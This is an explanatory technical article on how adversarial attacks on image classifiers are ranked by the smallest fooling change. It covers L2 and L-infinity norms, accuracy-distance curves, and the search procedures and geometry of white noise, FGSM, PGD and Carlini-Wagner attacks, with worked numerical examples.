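# Ranking adversarial attacks by the smallest input change that fools an image classifier: white noise, FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

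## What the smallest fooling change is and how it is measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early demonstration on deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich.

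Researchers can rank attacks by how small a change each one needs to fool a classifier. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) ran four attacks on the same networks. Carlini-Wagner, an optimisation method named after its two inventors, found the smallest changes. Next came projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and then the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one direction and follows it. White noise, which picks a direction at random, needed the largest changes. Whether that order holds elsewhere depends partly on how researchers define and measure "smallest".

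### Images, networks and the attacker

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each list has 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each list has 3,072. An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a change to the image is an arrow from that point to another.

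The network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A loss then measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

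During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. This gradient with respect to the input is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. For a very small change to the image, the rise in loss is approximately the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. For larger changes this approximation can be very inaccurate, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

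Computing this gradient directly requires the weights, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes an attacker with complete access to the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends the same assumption, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A network that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

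The decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where the two highest logits tie and the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. It divides the space into decision cells. Hoffman and colleagues drew flat slices through these cells for MNIST networks and found very ragged edges when they trained without regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme solutions). A circle in each picture marks the distance to the closest boundary within the slice. The closest boundary in all 784 dimensions is never farther away than that, and may be much nearer.

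### Two ways to measure a change

Write δ for the change, with entries δ₁ to δ_d. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|)

If all d pixel values in an image change by the same amount e, the change has an L-infinity length of e and an L2 length of e√d. MNIST images have 784 pixel values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, so √d is 28 for MNIST and about 55.4 for CIFAR-10. Changing every pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, therefore gives an L2 length of about 0.11 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, common in tests on CIFAR-10, allows L2 lengths up to about 1.74, and a limit of 0.3 on MNIST allows up to 8.4. A change reaches these maximum L2 lengths only if it alters every pixel value by the full limit. A change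 to a single pixel value has the same length in both norms.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Darkening one pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.5 gives a length of 0.5 in both L2 and L-infinity. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 gives an L2 length of 0.84 and an L-infinity length of 0.03, so the one-pixel change is smaller in L2 but larger in L-infinity. Any ranking of attacks is therefore relative to a norm, and Hoffman and colleagues used L2 for all four attacks.

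The measured distance also depends on the pixel scale, and networks often work on rescaled images. Hoffman and colleagues stretched CIFAR-10 values to run from -1 to 1, which would double every distance, and divided MNIST values by 0.3081, which would more than triple them, so they measured distances on the original 0-to-1 scale. Distances in older papers sometimes need conversion too. Szegedy and colleagues divided the L2 length by the square root of the number of pixels, so their average of 0.058 for one small MNIST network is an L2 length of about 1.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or roughly 2.8 in L2, produced no errors on the same network, which shows that the direction of a change matters as well as its length.

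Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, which gives a sense of what counts as a large change. In L-infinity, a change of 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can beat guessing at that distance.

Neither norm measures what a person sees. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) treats such measures as proxies for whether the change is perceptible and whether it alters the true class. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows a horse that is still clearly visible after a comparatively long change of 1.2, and concludes that the direction of a change matters as much as its length. How to measure perceptual distance is still an open question.

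### The minimal fooling distance

Take an image x whose correct class is y. Its minimal fooling distance is the answer to a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all changes δ, subject to two conditions:

- the class with the highest logit at x + δ is not y
- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. For the first, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) uses the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Suppose the network gives a handwritten 3 a logit of 7.1 for "3", 4.6 for "8" and less for everything else. The difference is 2.5, and a fooling change has to push it below zero.

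Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem as finding the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. With ten classes there are nine wrong labels, and the minimal fooling distance is the smallest of the nine targeted minima. Szegedy and colleagues called exact computation hard in general. The logits are not a convex function of the pixels, so a search can settle at a point on the decision boundary that no small adjustment improves, even though a closer point lies in another direction.

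Attacks therefore only approximate the minimal fooling distance, and they can overestimate it but never underestimate it. If an attack fools the network with a change of length 1.3, the minimal fooling distance is at most 1.3, however the attack found that change. If a second attack fools the same network on the same image with a change of length 0.9, that figure is closer to the true minimum, because neither figure can be below it. Researchers can therefore rank attacks without knowing the true minimum. However, this comparison gives only the order, and both figures may be far too high. A failed attack provides no upper bound, and its failure is not evidence of a lower bound unless the search was exhaustive.

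A lower bound on the smallest fooling change requires a proof that no change shorter than some length fools the classifier. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but substantially harder to carry out. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) formulates finding the smallest such change as a problem for an exact solver.

The bound from a weak attack can be very loose. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended network and measured the median size of the fooling changes each attack found across the test images. The median L2 distance was 5.2 for Gaussian noise, 1.4 for a one-step gradient attack and 1.1 for an iterated gradient attack. The true median is therefore at most 1.1, and using noise alone would have overstated it almost fivefold. Schott and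 colleagues also recorded the smallest change that any of their attacks found for each image. On a model they had designed to resist attack, the best single attack had a median of 2.4, and the combination had a median of 2.3. The combined median was slightly lower because no single attack found the smallest change for every image.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide attacks into two families by what they optimise. A fixed-budget attack receives a maximum distance ε in advance and tries to cause the largest possible error within it:

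maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

FGSM and PGD look for a change that fools the classifier within a fixed size limit, ε. They don't try to make the change any smaller than that, so its length may be a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary. The informative result is whether the attack succeeded at that ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner, looks for the shortest change that succeeds and returns a distance for each image. White noise involves no optimisation, and an experimenter can scale it up until the network makes an error.

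To compare the two families, researchers need a distance from both. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gets one from fixed-budget attacks by running a binary search on ε for each image. If the search starts with a range of 0 to 2, the first trial is at ε = 1. If the attack succeeds there, the next trial is at 0.5, and if it fails at 0.5, the next is at 0.75. Ten trials narrow the range to a width of about 0.002. The search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change, but an imperfect attack can succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one.

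Each trial runs the attack again, so the computation adds up. It is usually measured in queries, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define in *Adversarial Frontiers* as one forward or one backward pass through the network. A minimum-norm attack doesn't need this outer search because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, one set of distances gives the network's accuracy at every budget.

### From single images to a curve

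A test set yields one distance per image, and the accuracy-distance curve puts them together. At each distance ε, the curve's height is the share of images whose fooling distance is greater than ε. Here are invented L2 distances for five images and two attacks on the same network:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
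| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | ∞ | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The network misclassified image 1 before any attack changed it, so the distance for that image is zero. Attack A never fooled the network on image 5, so its distance for that image is infinite. Schott and colleagues count both cases this way.

Attack A's curve starts at 80%, the network's ordinary accuracy, because four of the five distances exceed zero. It drops to 60% at 0.4, to 40% at 0.9 and to 20% at 1.6, where it stays. The median distance is 0.9, the third of the five values in order, where the curve falls through 50%. Robust accuracy is the curve's height at a chosen distance, such as 60% at 0.5 or 40% at 1.0. Hoffman and colleagues used such curves to compare their four attacks, with 1,000 test images for each network and attack.

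Image 1's distance is zero because of how distance is defined here. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) instead measures the distance to any change in the network's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, so it doesn't need the correct label. Under that definition, image 1 would have a positive distance, and the curve would no longer start at the network's accuracy.

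Counting failures as infinite matters more, because leaving them out can make a weaker attack look stronger. Attack A's four finite distances average 0.725. If A had also failed on image 4, the remaining three would average only 0.43. Counting failures as infinite prevents this, but it makes the mean infinite, and therefore useless, whenever an attack fails on even one image. The median is less sensitive to failures, though *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that it also becomes infinite when an attack fails on more than half the images.

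Attack A's curve flattens at 20% accuracy because of a fault in the attack, so the plateau is not evidence that the network is robust. With no limit on the change, an attacker can always replace the picture with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, and treating failure to reach zero as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly.

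A stronger attack has a lower curve of accuracy against distance, but two attacks' curves can cross. For example, at a distance of 0.5, attack A might leave 60% of the images correctly classified and attack B 80%, so A is stronger. At 0.8, A might still leave 60% but B only 40%, so B is stronger. Published results often cover too few distances to show a crossing. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one distance.

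## How each of the four attacks searches and how a distance is read from it

An accuracy-distance curve requires one fooling distance for each image. To find it, white noise and FGSM pick a direction once and increase the change along it until the network misclassifies the image. PGD and Carlini-Wagner recompute the direction as they go, which takes many more passes through the network.

As before, x is the clean image and y is its correct class. In the formulas below, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The function sign replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1. The function clip sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

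### White noise

The experimenter draws one random number per pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero. Dividing the whole list by its own L2 length gives a direction v of length one, and every direction is equally likely. The noisy image at magnitude r is

x′ = clip(x + r · v)

Hoffman and colleagues keep v fixed and raise r until the network misclassifies the image. Each trial takes one forward pass. The attack computes no gradients and needs only the network's predicted class.

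If r rises in steps of 0.1 and the first error comes at 9.3, the search takes 93 forward passes. A coarser grid followed by bisection needs fewer. With steps of 1, the first error comes at 10, and four halvings then narrow the interval between 9 and 10 to a sixteenth, for 14 passes in all. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library of attacks, includes Gaussian and uniform noise attacks with a built-in line search of this general kind. As r grows, the classifier's answer may turn wrong, then right again, then wrong for good. A coarse grid can skip the first wrong stretch, and the reported distance is then too long, though it is still a valid upper bound on the minimal fooling distance.

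Clipping makes the actual change shorter than r. A black pixel already has the value 0, so negative noise leaves it unchanged, which halves its expected squared change. On an all-black image, clipping would reduce the L2 length to about 71% of r. MNIST images are mostly black, so the difference is considerable. Hoffman and colleagues correctly report the distance from the clean image to the clipped image.

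White noise has no founding paper as an attack. Szegedy and colleagues used it as a control, and two later papers defined its distance more formally. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) draws a direction v uniformly from the unit sphere and takes the distance to be the length of the smallest change to x, along v or −v, that alters the network's answer. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) avoids depending on a single draw by defining the distance as the smallest scaling at which random noise changes the answer with at least a chosen probability, such as one half.

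With a single draw, the distance for any one image depends on luck, although much of this variation averages out over 1,000 images. Drawing many directions for each image and keeping the shortest success would give smaller distances but require more queries, so a white noise result is hard to interpret without the number of draws.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, starting from a linear model. The model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w₁ to w_d, so a change δ moves the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by ε · m · d.

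This product grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity length stays at ε. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 3.9 even though no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range.

A neural network is not linear, but its loss is roughly linear close to x, with the gradient in the role of the weights. This gives the attack:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(g))

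If a three-pixel image has the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.02), the attack at ε = 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The linear approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.092. All three pixels move equally far, although the first accounts for 87% of the predicted rise.

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change with ε = 0.007. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the same L-infinity limit raises the loss more. This is not guaranteed for deep networks. When a logistic regression model was used to tell 3s from 7s, the attack raised its error rate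 from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

To get a distance from FGSM, Rauber and colleagues compute the gradient once and search for the smallest ε at which the perturbed image fools the network. Hoffman and colleagues do the same. Each trial then needs only one forward pass, as with white noise, and the two attacks differ only in direction. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues instead rerun each fixed-budget attack at every trial budget. Most of the FGSM implementations they tested used about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, even though the gradient at the clean image never changes.

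The line search looks along only one line, so the change it finds may still not be minimal, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Going farther along the line doesn't always help much either. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Even the smallest budgets halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and fell to almost zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

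The choice of norm matters too. Moving every pixel equally is the most efficient use of an L-infinity limit, but it wastes length in L2. The L2 version of the attack, which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write out, follows the gradient itself:

x′ = clip(x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂)

In the three-pixel example, the sign version has an L2 length of 0.173 and a predicted rise of 0.092, while a change of the same length along the gradient has a predicted rise of 0.140. Hoffman and colleagues used the sign version and measured its result in L2, which puts FGSM at some disadvantage. More generally, Carlini and Wagner say in fairness to FGSM that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to produce the smallest possible change.

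### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM by applying it many times with a small step α, under the name "basic iterative method":

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip_ε(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ. The function clip_ε keeps each pixel within ε of its clean value and inside the valid range. On a scale of 0 to 255 with ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255.

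"Adversarial examples in the physical world" changes each pixel by 1 per step and sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the allowed region, but few enough to keep the computation manageable. With one step of size α = ε, the method reduces to FGSM. With more steps, a pixel whose gradient changes sign moves back towards its clean value, so it can end up only two levels from that value after ten steps.

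In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent, the standard method for large optimisation problems with constraints. Each round takes a step and then projects, which means replacing a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The method is called descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. In L-infinity, the projection is the pixel-by-pixel clipping described above. An L2 version steps along g/‖g‖₂ and, if the total change δ is longer than ε, multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ to shrink it to length ε.

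Using only the sign of the gradient, or dividing the gradient by its length, makes every step the same size. Otherwise, an image that the network classifies very confidently would barely change, because its loss is almost flat. Mądry and colleagues say they chose sign steps because these make the step size simpler to set.

The number of steps times the step size should be larger than ε, so that the search can reach the edge of the region and still have steps left to move along it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, enough to travel 0.4. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they took 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, enough to travel 14. For their hardest test, they took 20 steps of the same size.

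### Random starts and restarts

Mądry and colleagues also begin PGD at a random point near the image. *Torchattacks* (2020), the report on another software library, describes this as adding a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to each pixel value before computing the first gradient. The loss can have many local maxima inside the allowed region, and a run from one starting point reaches only one of them. An experimenter can run PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network. Each restart requires as much computation as a full run.

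Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at clearly different changes, with angles of nearly 90 degrees between them, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD.

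Their own accuracy figures suggest that extra search still helps the attack. On an MNIST network they had trained to resist attack, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% of test images correctly classified, while 100 steps with 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image, left 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. The conjecture also concerns the highest loss within a fixed budget. Two points with the same loss can lie at different distances from the clean image, so similar losses are weak evidence that PGD has found the smallest change that fools the network.

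### Reading a distance from PGD

One way to get a distance is to stop the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Hoffman and colleagues do this, starting at the clean image and taking steps of 1/255, with a cap on how far any pixel may move. After k steps, the L-infinity length of the change is at most k/255. Its L2 length is at most about 0.11k on MNIST and 0.22k on CIFAR-10, and is shorter if some pixels have reversed direction.

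Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so an image that is misclassified after 15 steps takes about 30 queries. The distance is precise only to within the length of the last step, although bisecting that step would make it more precise. A more serious limitation is that the update rule raises the loss without accounting for the size of the perturbation. If the path crosses the decision boundary far from the original image, the search stops there, even if a closer crossing exists.

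A random start does not suit this method because the search would begin far from the original image, from which the distance is measured. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, uniform noise has an L2 length of about 4.8 before clipping.

The other way is to search for the smallest budget at which PGD succeeds. Cinà and colleagues start at a budget of 1 in L2 or 1/255 in L-infinity. They double the budget if the attack fails and halve it if the attack succeeds, until they have one budget that fails and a larger one that succeeds. They then bisect the interval. Unlike a plain binary search, this needs no upper limit chosen in advance.

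Suppose PGD can fool a network on some image at any L2 budget of 2.7 or more. The ten trials would go as follows:

| Trial | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, so double |
| 2 | 2 | fails, so double |
| 3 | 4 | succeeds, so bisect between 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 3 | succeeds |
| 5 | 2.5 | fails |
| 6 | 2.75 | succeeds |
| 7 | 2.625 | fails |
| 8 | 2.6875 | fails |
| 9 | 2.71875 | succeeds |
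| 10 | 2.703125 | succeeds |

The smallest successful budget is 2.703, within 0.004 of the right answer. But all ten trials share one query allowance. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of one forward and one backward pass each, so each trial gets about 100 steps. More trials would locate the threshold more precisely, but each would have fewer steps and so be a weaker attack, which might raise the threshold.

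These two procedures are both called PGD, but they can give quite different distances for the same network and image. Stopping at the first success uses a few dozen gradients on one path, while the budget search uses about a thousand on ten separate paths.

### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty in place of a limit

Carlini and Wagner published versions of their minimum-norm attack for L2, L-infinity and L0, which counts altered pixels. The ranking uses the L2 version.

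The difficulty is the condition that the network must answer wrongly. Clipping can enforce a limit on distance, but no simple projection moves an image into the set of misclassified images. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a penalty f, which is positive while the attack is failing and zero once it has succeeded. They then minimise a single sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

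The constant c sets how much the penalty counts relative to the squared length. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar sum, with cross-entropy as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the one they found most effective, f₆ in their list, uses the logits Z. For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, Rony and colleagues write it in this form (here without an optional confidence setting):

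f(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − highest other logit, 0)

This penalty is a hinge, which falls in proportion to the correct class's lead and stays at zero once that lead is gone. In the earlier example of a handwritten 3, with logits of 7.1 for "3" and 4.6 for "8", the penalty is 2.5. If a change brings the two logits to 5.9 and 5.6, the penalty is 0.3. Once "8" is ahead, the penalty is zero and has no gradient, so the search reduces only the squared length and moves back towards the clean image.

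The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a penalty based on logits instead of cross-entropy, which FGSM and PGD use, because the cross-entropy gradient varies too much during the search. Carlini and Wagner found that this gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest fooling image, a difference of more than 500,000 times. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. By contrast, the target class's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from a clean image to a fooling image, with a correlation above 0.9. On MNIST, the best of the seven penalties produced changes about a third as long as the worst.

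The original attack is targeted, meaning it aims for a particular wrong class. Its penalty is the highest logit of any other class minus the target's logit. To find the smallest change that produces any wrong class, Carlini and Wagner target each wrong class in turn and keep the closest result. They describe a single untargeted run as more efficient but often less accurate. Scionis and colleagues add that a run aimed at one class may reach a different wrong class, and that this also counts as a success when any error is acceptable.

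### Keeping the pixels valid

Clipping pixels to the valid range after every step can upset optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel in terms of a new variable w, which may take any value:

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A value of w = 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.982 and w = −3 gives 0.002. The optimiser can therefore adjust w freely without ever producing an invalid image. An exactly black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the scale is stretched very slightly.

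The change-of-variables formula helps the attack more through convenience than through added strength. On MNIST, with the f₆ penalty and a randomly chosen target class, the mean L2 distance was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with clipping after each step. A third method, which clipped inside the penalty, gave a mean of 4.11. It could leave pixels stuck outside the valid range, where the gradient is zero.

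To minimise the sum, Carlini and Wagner use Adam, an optimiser that researchers also use to train networks. Adam keeps a running average of each variable's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v. In simplified form, with a learning rate η, each step is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ / √vᵢ

Dividing by √vᵢ makes the steps for variables with small gradients similar in size to the rest, and the average in m smooths out rapid reversals. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found solutions as good as Adam's, but much more slowly. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps.

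### Why c needs a search

An example with one dimension shows what c does. Let s be the distance that the attack has moved, and suppose that the decision boundary is at s = 2 and the correct class's lead is 2 − s. The attack then has to

minimise s² + c · max(2 − s, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is 2s − c, which is zero at s = c/2. If c is below 4, the minimum is at that point, short of the boundary, because moving farther would add more squared length than it would remove in penalty. If c is 4 or more, the sum falls all the way to s = 2. Beyond the boundary the penalty is zero and s² keeps rising, so the minimum stays at s = 2.

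| c | Best s | Remaining lead | Does it reach the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | yes |

A huge c, as in the last row, would make the search unnecessary if the optimiser always found the exact minimum, but the optimiser moves in finite steps and can overshoot. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, c = 5 takes 80 steps to cross the boundary and lands at 2.003. With c = 100, the first three steps go to 1, 1.98 and 2.94, which overshoots the boundary by almost half the distance to it. In one dimension, the squared-length term brings s back to 2.003 after another 19 steps.

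Real images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the early steps also determine which part of the boundary the search approaches. Carlini and Wagner found that a large c often makes these steps greedy, meaning they follow whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, regardless of how long the change becomes. The search can then settle at a boundary point that is farther away than necessary, and reducing the length locally won't bring it to a closer one. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes were longer.

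The right value of c differs from image to image. Suppose that the boundary is at distance D and that the lead shrinks by k for every unit moved. The same calculation gives a minimum at s = ck/2, up to the boundary, so the smallest c that works is 2D/k. Here are three invented images:

| Image | Distance D | Slope k | Initial lead | Smallest c that works | Result with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
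| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | reaches the boundary |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | reaches it, but c is 20 times too large |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | stops at 1, well short of 3 |

The initial leads are similar, yet the values of c differ by a factor of 60. Nobody can calculate c beforehand, because the formula requires D, the distance the attack is trying to find. Rony and colleagues found an even wider range on real images from MNIST, where the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial images often needed higher values, as the formula would predict if their boundaries are farther away or their logits change more slowly.

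Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that succeeds, using a modified binary search. For image A, a search might begin with c = 1, which fails, and then try 10, which succeeds. Bisection gives 5.5 (success), 3.25 (failure), 4.375 (success) and so on towards 4. The smallest successful c does not always give the shortest change, but the change it gave was within 5% of the shortest available from any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

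### What Carlini-Wagner costs and what it returns

Each value of c requires a complete optimisation. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target class. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to run the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Other researchers usually run shorter versions. Hoffman and colleagues searched over c for 10 rounds, and Cinà and colleagues limited the whole attack to 2,000 queries. Later minimum-norm attacks, such as Rony and colleagues' DDN and Pintor and colleagues' FMN, avoid the search over c by adjusting the permitted distance during a single run.

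The distance is the length of the shortest successful change found at any step for any value of c. But Cinà and colleagues note that many attack implementations return the last image they produced, even when an earlier one was closer, so AttackBench itself records the closest successful image.

Carlini and Wagner's search can stop at a local minimum, so they also describe starting it from several random points, none farther from the image than the closest success so far. Their confidence setting κ, which replaces the zero in the hinge with −κ, makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by κ. A positive κ makes the change larger, so κ should be zero when measuring distance. An image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to them can undo a very small change. When it does, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until the image fools the network again.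 FGSM at ε = 0.1 rarely has this problem because its changes are much larger than the rounding error.

The name "CW" can also mislead. Mądry and colleagues use it for PGD run with Carlini and Wagner's loss function inside a fixed perturbation budget. That attack does not minimise distance, so its results are little evidence of where the minimum-norm attack belongs in the ranking.

### The four searches compared

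| Attack | Direction | Gradients per image | Intended norm | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | One random direction | 0 | None in particular; usually measured in L2 | The first magnitude that causes an error |
| FGSM | Sign of the loss gradient at the clean image | 1 | L-infinity | The first step size that causes an error |
| PGD, first success | Sign of the loss gradient, recomputed at every step | One per step, often a few dozen | L-infinity, with an L2 version | The first error, or the cap on pixel changes |
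| PGD, budget search | The same, within a new budget at each trial | Steps × trials, about 1,000 in AttackBench | L-infinity, with an L2 version | The set number of trials; the smallest successful budget gives the distance |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradient of squared length plus c times the hinge, recomputed at every step | Steps × values of c, up to 200,000 per target class in the original paper | L2, with L0 and L-infinity versions | The set number of steps and values of c; the shortest success gives the distance |

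## What geometry predicts about the order

If the decision boundary near an image is flat, a short calculation gives the smallest change that each attack will find. White noise needs a much larger change than the other three attacks, and FGSM and PGD tie. Real boundaries are curved, which gives repeated search an advantage over a single step but also means that no order is guaranteed.

### A flat boundary

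Take a linear classifier with two classes. Its score for an image z is w₁z₁ + … + w_dz_d + b, and its answer is correct while the score is positive. The margin m is the score at the clean image, so a fooling change has to lower the score by m. Moving directly against the weights lowers the score by ‖w‖₂ per unit of L2 length, and no other direction lowers it faster. The minimal fooling distance is therefore

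r = m / ‖w‖₂

FGSM moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. It reaches the boundary at ε = m/‖w‖₁. All d pixels have then moved by ε, so the L2 length is √d · m/‖w‖₁, and the ratio to the minimum is

√d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

This ratio is 1 if all the weights have the same size, and it approaches √d as one weight becomes much larger than the rest. With three weights of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02 and a margin of 0.4, the minimal distance is 0.50 and FGSM's is 0.75, a ratio of about 1.5. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the average absolute weight is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square weight, so the ratio is about 1.25. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* proves an equivalent limit for random weight directions as d grows.

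In L-infinity, FGSM has the advantage because it finds the smallest change that fools a linear model. If the model has 784 normally distributed weights, the change that is smallest in L2 is typically more than 2.5 times as large as FGSM's when both are measured in L-infinity.

Recomputing the gradient doesn't help PGD here, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. With sign steps, PGD follows the same line as FGSM and crosses the boundary at the same point, to within one step. Carlini-Wagner minimises the L2 length and finds a change of length r. With a flat boundary, Carlini-Wagner therefore ranks first, and FGSM and PGD tie about 25% farther out. Hoffman and colleagues ran PGD with sign steps and still found smaller changes than with FGSM, so that gap must come from something this model leaves out.

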